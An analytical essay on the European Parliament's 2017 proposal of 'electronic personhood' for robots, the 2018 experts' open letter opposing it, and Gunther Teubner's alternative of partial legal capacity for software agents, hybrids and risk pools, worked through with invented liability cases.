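# Gunther Teubner and the European Union's "electronic personhood" debate

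## The European Parliament's electronic person and the 2018 letter against it

The debate over electronic personhood goes back to the European Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that would themselves owe compensation for damage. In April 2018, more than 150 experts responded with an open letter opposing legal personality for robots in any form. Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law and legal sociologist, writes about software that makes decisions its programmers could not predict. He also rejects the electronic person, but he wants the law to recognise three narrower statuses for software, each matched to what the software does. The two sides disagree about whether a program that decides for itself should have any standing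 of its own in private law (the law of contract and of compensation for damage), and how far that standing should reach.

### Legal capacity and the responsibility gap

Suppose a pharmacy leases a small delivery robot that learns its routes from experience. The robot swerves around a pram, in a way nobody programmed, and knocks over a cyclist. She breaks a wrist and loses a month's earnings. Who owes her compensation?

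Only someone with legal capacity can owe it. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties in law, and the cyclist has it because she is a human being. If the pharmacy is a company, it has legal capacity as a legal person, which is an entity other than a human being that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. A company can sign a lease, own a van and be sued. Some writers, including Baeyaert (2025) in *Beyond Personhood*, use "legal personhood" to mean the capacity itself. The robot has no legal capacity because the law treats it as a thing, like the bicycle.

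So the cyclist has to find a human being or a company to hold liable. She can try to show that the pharmacy breached a duty of care, or she can turn to product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. Under the 1985 EU directive, in force during the debate, she would have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If the staff followed the manual exactly, the robot worked as its makers intended and no expert can identify a defect, nobody is liable and she bears the loss herself. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap, in which software causes damage but nobody has to pay because no human being breached a duty.

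A legislature can close such a gap without changing the robot's legal status by imposing strict liability, which makes a party liable for damage from a permitted but dangerous activity even if it breached no duty. The pharmacy would then pay simply because its robot hurt someone. Anyone arguing for an electronic person has to explain why strict liability would not be enough.

### From the draft report to the resolution

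Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg and vice-chair of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, presented her draft report on 31 May 2016. It was "a draft report, not a bill", as Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016) pointed out that July, and any decision was years away. News outlets nevertheless announced that the EU was about to turn robots into persons.

The committee approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to two, with two abstentions. The draft wording quoted in MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017) gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. The text Parliament adopted omits the phrase about rights and keeps only the responsibility for damage. This omission matters for the 2018 letter because much of its legal argument is about rights.

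When Parliament voted on 16 February 2017, the dispute was mostly about jobs. The committee's version, Delvaux's (2017) *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, contained a recital (one of the numbered reasons at the head of a resolution) on taxing the work robots do. The plenary deleted it and refused to endorse a universal basic income. Delvaux tweeted that she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report*. Parliament kept the recitals on liability almost word for word.

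Official accounts disagree on the result, though both show a majority of more than three to one. Parliament's press release, reprinted in Deccan Chronicle's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, lists 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, and Agence Europe reported the same numbers. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary of the procedure, lists 451, 138 and 20. Neither publication explains the difference, but one count may belong to a different ballot, since records collected by Parltrack show that members also voted separately that day on single recitals, paragraphs and amendments.

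### What Parliament asked for

In the recitals, the European Parliament argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its maker or owner. Existing rules work where a robot's conduct can be traced to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. Where a robot takes autonomous decisions, the Parliament concluded, "the traditional rules will not suffice", because they would not identify who must pay. It made a similar point about contracts, writing that machines that choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude agreements "make the traditional rules inapplicable".

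Parliament weakened its case for a liability gap by conceding in the same passage that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Where strict liability applies, an injured person's claim does not depend on anyone having foreseen the robot's behaviour. The recitals therefore establish, at most, a gap in the cases that strict liability does not cover, and Parliament did not say how extensive those cases are.

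Paragraph 59 lists six solutions for the Commission to examine. Under (a), producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to take out insurance, as car owners do. Option (b) is a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage. Under (c), manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into the fund or jointly took out insurance would have limited liability. Option (d) leaves open whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when the robot goes on the market, or throughout its life. Under (e), each robot would carry a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the fund's contributors and the limit on compensation for damage to property.

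In clause (f), members asked the Commission to consider giving robots a "specific legal status" "in the long run", so that at least the most advanced autonomous machines could have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status would "possibly" extend to cases where robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently".

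Options (a) to (e) already provide most of what an electronic person would need: money set aside for a robot, a public register and a limit on what the contributors can lose. Under (f), the cyclist would claim against the robot instead of the pharmacy, the manufacturer, an insurer or a fund. Her compensation would then depend on where the robot's money came from, who spoke for it in court, and whether she could still sue the manufacturer if the money ran out, but the clause doesn't specify any of these.

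Parliament's request was modest. Paragraph 59 applies the verbs "explore, analyse and consider" to "all possible legal solutions". Elsewhere in the resolution, members did ask for a directive and set out its recommended contents in an annex. The annex includes compulsory insurance, a supplementary fund and an evaluation of strict liability, but not electronic persons. The resolution was also not binding. The Commission could refuse the request but had to give its reasons, as the press release in the Deccan Chronicle explained.

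The neighbouring paragraphs also avoid making the robot liable. In paragraph 56, members wrote that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", and that a person's share should grow with the instructions and training they gave the machine. Paragraph 53 leaves the Commission to choose between strict liability, under which a victim has to prove only damage and causation, and a "risk management approach", under which the person best able to reduce the risk pays. Under either option, the cyclist could sue a person or a company.

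The Commission might have lacked the power to go further even if it had wanted to. At a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018, the lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU can confer legal personality on robots. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), the most likely legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise national rules for the internal market, but it would be hard to base an entirely new civil law regime on that power.

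### The open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS, feared that the idea would survive these qualifications. The Commission was drafting its first strategy on artificial intelligence, and she thought it might include a legal personality for autonomous robots. She modelled her open letter on one of Elon Musk's. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she told the people she was asking to sign that its purpose was "to fight against this drift".

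The letter is dated 5 April 2018, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). It had 156 signatories from 14 European countries when Delcker (2018) reported on it six days later in Politico's *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*. By 8 June it had 257, according to the RENFORCE Blog. They came from robotics, artificial intelligence, law, medicine and ethics, and some were company heads or politicians. They included Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE's robotics society. The addressees included the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

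The signatories first dispute the responsibility gap itself, calling it incorrect that liability for damage by self-learning robots would be impossible to prove. In the passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia, they write that people who make this claim overrate what even the best robots can do, have only a shallow grasp of what makes a robot unpredictable, and take too much of their picture of robots from science fiction. Speakers at the Utrecht seminar made a more detailed version of this objection. Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence", and the speakers replied that one could still trace the human involvement in any existing robot.

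This was a fair judgement of the robots of 2018, but a weaker answer to paragraph 59(f), which concerned "the long run" and only the most sophisticated machines. An argument based on what robots cannot yet do also loses force as they improve, whereas the legal argument would not. The signatories meant the legal argument to hold "whatever the legal status model", a phrase quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*, a later essay against personhood for AI. They consider three models and reject each. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* includes the full text of the letter.

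The letter's signatories begin with the natural person, the legal term for a human being. They argue that a robot with a status derived from this model would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. These would conflict with the rights of human beings, so the status would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. But nobody in Parliament had proposed human rights for robots, and the plenary's text contained only a duty to pay. James Hughes, a sociologist who thinks that future robots might deserve rights, disputed the claim about conflicting rights. He told Gizmodo Australia that the argument was circular, and that if the worry was a conflict between robot rights and human rights, all rights conflict with one another.

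Supporters of the proposal had legal entities such as companies in mind as their model. The signatories argue that this model cannot fit because a legal entity presupposes human beings who represent and direct it, and a robot has no such people behind it. The first premise describes ordinary companies well enough, but the second depends on the design of the status. A statute could require the owner to appoint a representative, and Delvaux herself told Delcker that a robot would always remain a machine with a human backing it. But the signatories could fairly reply that if a human does direct the robot, a court can hold that human liable and the new legal person is unnecessary, and if nobody directs it, the robot is not comparable to a company.

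The last model the signatories consider is the Anglo-Saxon trust, in which a trustee holds and manages assets for the benefit of another. French and German law have rough counterparts in the *fiducie* and the *Treuhand*. The signatories object that a trust is extremely complex and demands specialised skills, that it would not settle who is liable, and that it would still require a human trustee in the last resort. This last objection is hard to reconcile with their objection to the company model, which was that no human being stands behind the robot.

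The letter's bigger weakness is its assumption that only three models are available. The signatories gave good reasons against copying an existing form of personality wholesale, but eliminating three models proves that no status is possible only if there is no fourth. Parliament had spoken of a "specific legal status" and of a new category "with its own specific features", and a limited capacity designed for software, of the kind Teubner proposes, derives from none of the three.

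A simpler point, which Nevejans made to the press, probably persuaded many readers: "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers." Sharkey called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". The worry has some basis in the resolution, since option (c) offers limited liability to those who contribute to a fund. But it is doubtful that manufacturers in general wanted the electronic person. Delcker did find some among its supporters, but the industry association EUnited Robotics also considered the status unnecessary, in a statement carried by The Robot Report. It also opposed compulsory insurance and the fund, citing their cost.

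Instead of an electronic person, the signatories asked for an "actionable framework" (quoted in TechSPARK) for innovative and reliable robotics, with the protection of users and third parties at the heart of all EU provisions. They wanted lawmakers to take their time and weigh psychological, social and ethical effects as well as economic ones. Delcker reported that they argued existing civil law was sufficient, but they do not claim this in the letter, which begins with their statement that European rules for robotics are worth creating. The letter contains no rule on liability, so the cyclist could not use it to work out whom to sue.

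Delvaux replied on 13 April in a press release, which Hansens summarised in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report. She said that Parliament had asked for a study of the implications, and that she herself preferred to place liability on the person best able to prevent the risk. She had already told Delcker that she was unsure whether electronic personality was a good idea, but was "more and more convinced" that current law could not cope with self-learning machines. She and the proposal's opponents were closer on who should pay than the headlines suggested.

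The Commission published its communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. PubAffairs Bruxelles listed its aims as supporting AI in sectors from transport to health, connecting and strengthening research centres, and encouraging testing. The communication did not take up the electronic person. It is hard to say how much the letter had to do with this, because the letter had been public for less than two weeks, Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider the idea, and the rapporteur was no longer defending it. The EU later used product liability law to cover damage caused by software.

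## Teubner's partial legal capacity for software agents

The signatories of the open letter looked for an existing kind of legal person that a robot could resemble and found none. Teubner starts with the more basic question of what makes anything an actor. He had worked out much of his answer ten years before Parliament voted on its resolution. His answer comes from sociology, and it is why he thinks software can have a legal status without having a mind.

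### Actors without minds

*Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007) begins with a trial from 1522, when a church court in Autun summoned the local rats for destroying barley crops. The rats' lawyer won the case by default through procedural arguments. Teubner used the trial to argue that societies have differed greatly over who can act, and that modern thought has narrowed the list to human individuals. Companies fit this list badly, so many economists treat a company as a bundle of contracts between individuals, in which only people really act.

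Teubner prefers the account of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a company consists of messages rather than people. The orders, minutes and invoices of the pharmacy that leased the delivery robot, for example, refer to one another, and some describe the pharmacy itself, including its purpose and who may sign on its behalf. When a manager signs an order, the supplier treats the order as the pharmacy's action, and the pharmacy still owes the supplier money even if all its owners and staff leave. For Luhmann, a collective actor exists once a chain of messages describes itself and people attribute actions to what it describes.

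Luhmann allowed only human beings and organisations to count as actors, but Teubner saw no compelling reason for that limit. He borrowed the term "actant" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour for a non-human thing that people deal with as an actor although it lacks most human abilities. He argued that people do this to cope with uncertainty. Someone playing chess against IBM's computer Deep Blue cannot work out what is going on inside it, but she can make a move, watch the reply and adjust, on the assumption that each side's choice depends on the other's. Instead of asking what causes the computer's moves, she asks how an opponent will respond, which she can test.

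Exchanges with software agents can be communication in Luhmann's strict sense, which requires information, an utterance that conveys it, and someone who understands it as an utterance. All three are present when a program answers a query and the user takes the output as an answer. The program does not need a mind, a soul or empathy, because on this theory the people who deal with it make it an actor.

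In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, Teubner (2019) closely compares software to companies. He treats a company as a chain of messages and software as a flow of information, and argues that in both cases society attributes action to a process of communication. He was more careful in 2007, when he conceded that organisations have communicative abilities that other non-humans lack and lowered the requirements for software accordingly. The earlier version is easier to defend, since a company's messages include statements about the company, while a purchasing program may never produce a description of itself. The comparison shows that an actor needs no mind, but not that software is an actor in the same full sense as a company.

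The law does not have to recognise every actor that society recognises. Social movements, as Teubner pointed out, are powerful in politics but have no legal rights or duties. Each field sets its own criteria for who counts as an actor, so private law needs its own test.

### When software acts autonomously in law

Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, the long article behind the 2019 essay of the same name, proposed a legal status "carefully calibrated" to the role that software plays. In the essay, Teubner sets three tests for when software acts autonomously in the legal sense, and it must meet all of them:

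1. The software has to choose between alternatives.
2. It has to make the choice by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

Suppose the pharmacy buys its stock through software. The program is a software agent in Teubner's sense if it has learned from thousands of past orders how to weigh price, delivery time and shelf life, and nobody can predict or explain its choice of supplier. A program that reorders bandages whenever the shelf is empty does not qualify, because it has no alternatives to choose from. Nor does one that always picks the cheapest supplier, because it has only one criterion. A program that weighs price, delivery time and shelf life by a fixed formula does not qualify either, because its programmer can recalculate every result.

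The tests identify decisions under uncertainty. Anyone who hands such decisions to software loses control of the outcome, which creates the problem of responsibility. Teubner deliberately sets a low threshold. He doesn't require the software to learn by itself or rewrite its own code, let alone have consciousness or a digital conscience, because people would suffer uncompensated damage long before any machine met such a standard. In *Digital Personhood?*, an English summary from 2018, Teubner still expected software agents to "pursue their own goals". The 2019 tests leave this out, which makes them easier for a court to apply.

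The requirement that nobody can explain the behaviour is harder to justify. An engineer might study the delivery robot's logs and find that it mistook the pram's shadow for a kerb. The behaviour would then have an explanation, even though nobody could have foreseen it and nobody breached a duty. Read literally, the test would exclude the robot and leave the cyclist without compensation, which is the result Teubner wants to avoid. Better diagnostic tools would also shrink the class of software agents, even if the software behaved exactly as before. It would make more sense to ask only whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

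### Acting for a principal

Teubner uses the term "autonomy risk" for the danger that software will make a wrong decision even though every human involved did their job. This risk arises in digital assistance, where software makes its own decisions in the interest of a principal. His remedy is to give the software partial legal capacity. What that capacity covers depends on whether the software is concluding a contract, performing one, or causing damage to a third party.

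When a pharmacy's program orders bandages, most German private lawyers attribute the order to the pharmacy, as if a manager had typed it. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction, because nobody at the pharmacy decided on that contract. He argues that the program itself makes the contractual declaration in the pharmacy's name, like a human agent with authority to buy. For this it needs only the legal capacity to represent someone else. It is not a party to the contract, so it does not own the bandages, and the supplier cannot sue it for the price. It needs no assets for this role and acquires no fundamental rights.

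Teubner argues that a program can make a binding declaration without being aware of doing so, because German law no longer requires this awareness of people either. The Federal Court of Justice asks whether others may understand the behaviour as a binding declaration, and whether the person making it should have recognised this. Teubner argues that programmers can write such social norms into software.

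But software does not need legal capacity for an automated purchase to be valid. Under the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Teubner discussed in 2007, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Legal capacity matters more when the program exceeds its instructions. Under the prevailing German view, the principal then bears the entire risk, which many writers consider excessive, according to *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), the revised German edition of a book by Teubner and Anna Beckers, a private-law scholar at Maastricht. Under ordinary agency law, an agent who exceeds its authority generally does not bind the principal, and the other side has to turn to the agent. That would protect the pharmacy at the supplier's expense, since the program has nothing to pay with, so the rules of agency would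 need some adjustment.

Partial legal capacity makes a clearer difference when software performs a contract. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a party answers for the fault of the people it uses to perform its obligations. Most German lawyers do not apply the section to software, because a program without legal capacity cannot be such a helper. If the operator can prove that it breached no duty itself, the customer bears the loss. Teubner wants the law to treat the software agent as a helper, so that its breach counts against the operator. He appeals to equal treatment, arguing that a company that would be liable for an employee's mistake should also be liable when it gives the same job to a program. This is probably his most persuasive argument, and it does not depend on his sociology.

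Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, apply the rule to a dispute over robo-advice (investment advice or management by software). The Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Ki-kan sued the investment broker Costa for $23 million over losses made by K1, a computer that searched online sources to gauge investors' mood and predict US stock futures. On 14 February 2018 Li lost over $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. If Costa had agreed to manage the portfolio and delegated the work to K1, he would be liable for K1's breaches of the contract.

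For this, K1 needs only the capacity to perform Costa's obligations and therefore to breach them. It owes Li nothing itself. Beckers and Teubner think courts could recognise this capacity without waiting for legislation, as they have done for some associations of people. But Beckers and Teubner describe the stop-loss order as an unlawful decision without identifying the duty it broke. A broker does not normally promise a profit, so Li would have to show that the trade fell below the standard the contract required, and the size of his loss would not prove that.

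The cyclist knocked over by the delivery robot has no contract with the pharmacy, so she would have to rely on the rule for damage outside contract, under which the principal is liable for the software agent's wrongful decisions. Beckers and Teubner require that the principal delegated a task calling for autonomous decisions, that no programmer could foresee or explain the agent's wrongful act, that the act breached a duty of care, and that it caused the damage. The pharmacy would then pay even if its staff had done everything right. Compensation would also cover financial losses that do not result from injury or property damage.

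However, her claim can succeed only if the robot's decision was wrongful. If a careful human courier would also have swerved to avoid the pram, the pharmacy probably owes her nothing. The robot has legal capacity here only in the sense that it can breach a duty of care. It has no debts, and she cannot sue it, whereas she could have sued an electronic person.

Teubner's argument from equal treatment is weaker for accidents than for contracts. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for an employee's wrongful act by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. The rule that Beckers and Teubner propose includes no such defence, so the pharmacy could be liable for a robot's accident when it would not be liable for a human courier's. They would hold only the user liable as principal, reasoning that the user chose to delegate the task, but the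 manufacturer would still be subject to product liability.

### A different status for each situation

Teubner wrote in 2018 that his three solutions could exist side by side, with the choice depending on how people use the software. Although he treats digital autonomy as a matter of degree, machines do not move from one solution to the next as they become more intelligent. The same language model could be an agent when it orders stock for a pharmacy, part of a hybrid when it drafts an article back and forth with a reporter, and an element of a risk pool when it trades among thousands of other programs.

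The legal treatment depends on whether a court can single out a decision as the software's own. If it can, the principal answers for it. If human and machine contributions have merged, the court looks to the association, and if many programs have interacted, it looks to a pool. A very capable trading program may therefore have less individual status than a simple purchasing agent. Even full personhood, which Teubner (2024) calls premature in *My Numerous Detours*, would depend on a new social role for software rather than a particular level of intelligence.

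### Hybrids and the wrongly accused

Teubner uses the term "association risk" for situations where people and software work together so closely that nobody can tell whose decision caused the damage. In a 2007 lecture, he had already described hybrids of people and machines as having preferences that differ from those of their members, much as a company's interests differ from its managers'. In 2018, he suggested that the association itself could become the party to a contract and that courts could assess its conduct as a whole.

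Beckers and Teubner illustrate the problem with a fictitious case based on the Panama Papers, the leaked documents about offshore companies. An international group of journalists uses software to label, sort and select a huge number of files. The software works as its makers intended and the journalists check its results carefully, but their combined work leads to an accusation against someone who did nothing wrong. The injured person may have no single error, by either the journalists or the software, on which to base a claim.

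The proposed solution is network liability, also termed enterprise liability in the book. A court attributes the false accusation to the hybrid, then makes its participants pay, including the software's producer and programmers and the human members. The injured person must prove that the collective decision caused the damage, but not who contributed what. They claim against the centre of the network, usually the producer, so they do not have to find every participant. That party can then recover money from the others according to their economic benefit and control. García-Micó, a Barcelona legal scholar who reviewed the English edition, traces part of this idea to American market-share liability, which courts developed in the 1980s so that victims of the drug diethylstilbestrol could obtain compensation.

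In the journalism case, the centre could be the news organisation or the software's producer, so the injured person might still sue the wrong one. The case is also invented, so it can show how the rule would operate but not how often people and software become so entangled that ordinary liability fails.

Beckers and Teubner seem surer about who should be liable for a hybrid than about its legal status, which has changed from one version of their work to the next. According to García-Micó, the English edition, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2021/22), combined network liability with a limited legal capacity for the network. In their 2023 article, Beckers and Teubner described rights and duties for the hybrid itself as a possible future solution, but preferred a middle course in which the software is only a node in a network whose members are liable. The German edition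 of 2024 separates the two ideas, proposing network liability under present law and full legal subjectivity for hybrids as a future reform, although its opening chapter suggests considering only a limited subjectivity.

### The flash crash and the risk pool

On 6 May 2010, share prices in New York plunged in the flash crash, with losses in the billions. US prosecutors blamed the crash on one trader, Navinder Sarao, who they said had placed false orders to mislead other traders' programs. Beckers and Teubner accept that these orders triggered the crash, but they attribute most of the damage to high-speed trading programs so similar that they reinforced one another's moves. This is the network risk, where nobody can identify one program that caused the loss. Treating each program as a separate agent would only give a lawyer more candidates to search through.

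For such cases the authors propose a risk pool, a group defined by law whose members are jointly liable. It would pay through a fund under the financial market authorities. Users and producers of trading software would finance the fund through a small market access fee based on their market share. After serious damage, the authority could also call on the firms best able to repair it and order a "digital clean-up", as the authors call it, for example by making firms slow their programs down. Their model is the US Superfund for environmental damage. According to García-Micó, they would like a worldwide agreement on such funds but consider a European one more realistic, and hope other countries would adopt the same standard.

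In Teubner's scheme, software in a risk pool has no legal capacity. This is another change in his position, since his 2018 summary still counted risk pools among the non-human actors that would receive limited legal personhood. By 2019 he had concluded that personification reaches its limits in complex networks, where there is no longer an identifiable actor to personify.

Beckers and Teubner would have the fund compensate investors only when the interconnected programs broke a law or a rule of conduct for trading, so that it does not insure people against ordinary market swings. But they say that each program in a flash crash acts correctly on its own, and they do not explain which rule the programs would then have broken together. The 2010 crash is also an awkward example because Beckers and Teubner apply the rules for agents or hybrids where a court can identify human involvement, and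 Sarao's false orders look like such involvement.

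## Why Teubner rejects the electronic person but wants a legal status

Parliament asked the Commission to consider making programs pay compensation out of their own assets, but none of Teubner's three statuses would do this. He agrees with the open letter's signatories on that point, although he probably reached his position before they wrote the letter, and his reasons are mostly different from theirs.

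### From the 2017 manuscript to the 2024 verdict

Teubner seems to have drafted his long article before the open letter, though he published the German version five months after it, on 10 September 2018. His 2019 essay links to a manuscript of the article with a file name dated 18 December 2017, ten months after Parliament's vote and more than three months before the letter. In the article's abstract, Teubner rules out "complete legal personification" for software agents, for associations of people and computers, and for networks of programs. He took the same position in his English summary of June 2018 and in the 2019 essay, without naming the resolution or the letter in either.

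The book he wrote with Beckers is blunter. The English edition, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, has a section headed "The Overshooting Reaction: Full Legal Subjectivity for E-Persons?" In the German edition of 2024, Beckers and Teubner write that many critics, including the letter's signatories, were right to oppose Parliament's proposal. They add that a congress of German lawyers rejected the idea and that Parliament later dropped it. But they reject the idea only for the present. Their reasoning starts from what people use software for, and they do not work through the letter's arguments.

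### The case against full personhood

A company can pay damages from the money it earns and keeps by doing business for itself. The program that orders bandages for the pharmacy works for the pharmacy, which keeps the saving when the program finds a bargain. Beckers and Teubner use the term "digital entrepreneur" for software that would do business for itself, and they argue that today's software agents are not digital entrepreneurs because they make decisions for people and organisations. A program that earns nothing can pay damages only if someone else provides the money, so making the pharmacy's program an electronic person would be a roundabout way of collecting from the pharmacy or the manufacturer.

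Beckers and Teubner turn to the German legal scholar Susanne Beck for a concrete design. She proposes that every machine be listed in a public register, like the one for companies, and acquire its legal status on registration. Before anyone used the machine in public, its manufacturer and users would pay in a sum based on where it would work and how dangerous, capable and autonomous it was. The machine would keep its status if it were sold. Anyone dealing with it could use its registration number to find out how much money backed it and who had a stake in it.

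Beck's design combines the electronic person with the register and the fund that Parliament listed as separate options. It also specifies where the robot's money would come from, which clause (f) does not. Beckers and Teubner object that the money would be dead capital. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 delivery robots each have €30,000 set aside, and ten of them each cause a €100,000 loss in one year. The contributors have tied up €30 million, but the ten victims receive only €300,000 of the €1 million they lost, because the other €29.7 million belongs to robots that harmed nobody. A common fund of €1 million would have paid every victim in full. This is a good argument against separate capital for each machine, but Parliament had also suggested a general fund for all smart robots, which would avoid the problem.

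Insurance would tie up less money, but Beckers and Teubner point out that compulsory policies usually cap what they pay. Car insurance can be capped too, but the driver still owes the rest. If the electronic person is the only debtor, the victim has nobody left to sue once its insurance runs out.

They also warn that if the new legal person had limited liability, as companies usually do, programmers, manufacturers and users would escape responsibility. Nevejans had made much the same complaint to the press. Whether this would happen depends on how a legislature designs the status, because a statute could keep these people and companies liable alongside the robot. The European Parliament had also written a safeguard into paragraph 52, under which, except for damage to property, the future law should "in no way restrict" the type or extent of compensation merely because a non-human agent caused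 the damage. If the cyclist with the broken wrist could claim only from an electronic person with €30,000, that would fit badly with the paragraph.

Some supporters of electronic persons would go much further than Parliament and give them fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the right to do business. Against this, Beckers and Teubner rely on the American law professor Lynn LoPucki, who warns that electronic persons could accumulate wealth, invest it in capital markets and take part in politics without the constraints that apply to human beings. Beckers and Teubner also predict a harmful rush to found electronic persons, which the law could no longer control. This is one of their weaker points, because they don't explain why a registrar could not refuse an application.

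Finally, they object that electronic personhood would not help victims of hybrids or interconnected programs, who still could not identify the electronic person responsible.

Beckers and Teubner still oppose going back to treating software as a tool. They argue that if nobody pays for a program's wrong decisions, the law in effect subsidises the least controllable uses of software, and companies will use software more than they should. They cite the philosopher Christian List, who warns that firms could delegate high-risk decisions to AI and then use its unpredictability as an excuse.

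### Who pays for a loss of €100,000

In another invented case, a clinic pays the pharmacy to store vaccines worth €100,000 in a cold room. The pharmacy leaves the cooling to a software agent that weighs electricity prices, spare capacity and the needs of different medicines. One night the agent lets the room warm up to save power, and the vaccines spoil. The staff had chosen, maintained and supervised the agent properly. Nobody could have predicted or explained its decision, but a careful human storekeeper would not have made it.

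| Rule | Who pays | The clinic receives | The clinic loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only rule that requires fault | Nobody | €0 | €100,000 |
| Electronic person with €30,000 of capital | The program, from money that its manufacturer and user paid in | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Teubner's scheme | The pharmacy | €100,000 | €0 |

The table's entry for the electronic person is based on the assumption that the program has no insurance and that nobody else is liable. Under Teubner's scheme, the pharmacy pays in full because the program's breach of the storage contract is attributed to the pharmacy.

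Larger losses would widen the gap. In the dispute over the trading computer K1, €30,000 would have covered less than one per cent of what Li lost. Beck would presumably require much more capital for a trading computer than for a cold room, but someone would have to estimate the largest likely loss in advance. Under Teubner's scheme nobody has to make that estimate, because the principal owes the full loss.

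If the pharmacy is insolvent, the clinic recovers more under electronic personhood. Suppose the pharmacy's creditors receive ten cents on the euro. The clinic gets €10,000 under Teubner's scheme, but would get €30,000 from an electronic person whose capital the pharmacy's other creditors could not touch. The liability rule that Beckers and Teubner propose for digital assistance does not require the principal to take out insurance or set money aside. A legislature could add compulsory insurance, and would probably need to if small firms were to run software that can cause large losses.

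The result also changes if the program's decision was reasonable. Suppose a power cut left enough electricity for only one cold room, and the program saved a stock of insulin that patients needed that night. A careful storekeeper would have done the same, so the program breached no duty, and the clinic would receive nothing under Teubner's scheme. Parliament's proposal would make the electronic person responsible for "any damage" and doesn't mention wrongful decisions, so the clinic could still claim its €30,000. Beckers and Teubner would consider this a mistake, since they think liability for software should depend on whether its decision was unlawful.

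Their scheme also puts the whole cost on the pharmacy, while under Beck's design the manufacturer and the user both contribute. Some writers think it unfair to burden the user alone, and regard the manufacturer, or the firm that supplies the updates, as a principal too. Beckers and Teubner reply that each party should bear the risk it creates, which for the pharmacy is the risk of delegating the task. That division is reasonable when the user is a bank with its own engineers, but a pharmacy can do very little to improve the program's decisions, even though it can choose whether to use the program.

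A supporter of the electronic person could propose keeping the pharmacy liable for the €70,000 missing in the table. The clinic would then be paid in full, but the program's capital would be little more than a deposit, which a legislature can require without creating a new legal person. Teubner's scheme faces a similar challenge. The fault rule in the table is the alternative he can most easily argue against, but strict liability could also make the pharmacy pay the full €100,000 without giving the program any legal status.

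### What Parliament and the signatories meant

Beckers and Teubner make the 2017 resolution sound more ambitious than it was. They write that Parliament called for legislation giving robots a status with special rights and duties. Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider a status, and had dropped the draft's reference to rights. Beckers and Teubner next discuss the fundamental rights that some writers want for electronic persons, so a reader could easily conclude that Parliament wanted free speech for robots. LoPucki's warning about political participation therefore applies to those writers rather than to Parliament. The objections about money do apply to Parliament's idea, because a robot cannot make good any damage unless it has something to pay with.

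The second half of clause (f) comes closer to Teubner's own view. The European Parliament suggested "possibly applying electronic personality" where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. Teubner's standard example of digital assistance, a program that chooses a supplier and concludes a contract, does both. But Parliament suggested the same electronic personality for these cases as for accidents. It did not separate the ability to act for someone else from the ability to own assets and owe debts, and Teubner's scheme depends on that separation.

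Pagallo (2018), a legal scholar in Turin, made the same distinction in a paper published on the day Teubner's German article appeared. He argued that scholars and policymakers often confuse "legal agenthood" with legal personhood. He wanted lawmakers to think seriously about new forms of agenthood for AI in contracts and business law, but to rule out full personhood for the foreseeable future. Parliament did not draw this distinction in 2017, and the letter's signatories would have needed different arguments if it had.

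Their three arguments hardly apply to partial legal capacity as it stands. Teubner's agent acquires no human rights, always has a principal and owns nothing that a trustee would have to manage. The arguments are stronger against the full legal subjectivity that Beckers and Teubner envisage for hybrids in the future, although a hybrid at least has human members.

German opponents of any legal status for software object more broadly that it would violate human dignity and therefore the constitution. Teubner replied in 2019 that they were contradicting themselves. He argued that if delegating decisions to software is unconstitutional, the law should forbid it rather than allow companies to delegate and then pretend that a human made the decision. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts automated contracts, but it does not prove that the program needs a legal status. A court could admit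 that the software made the decision and still hold the company liable directly.

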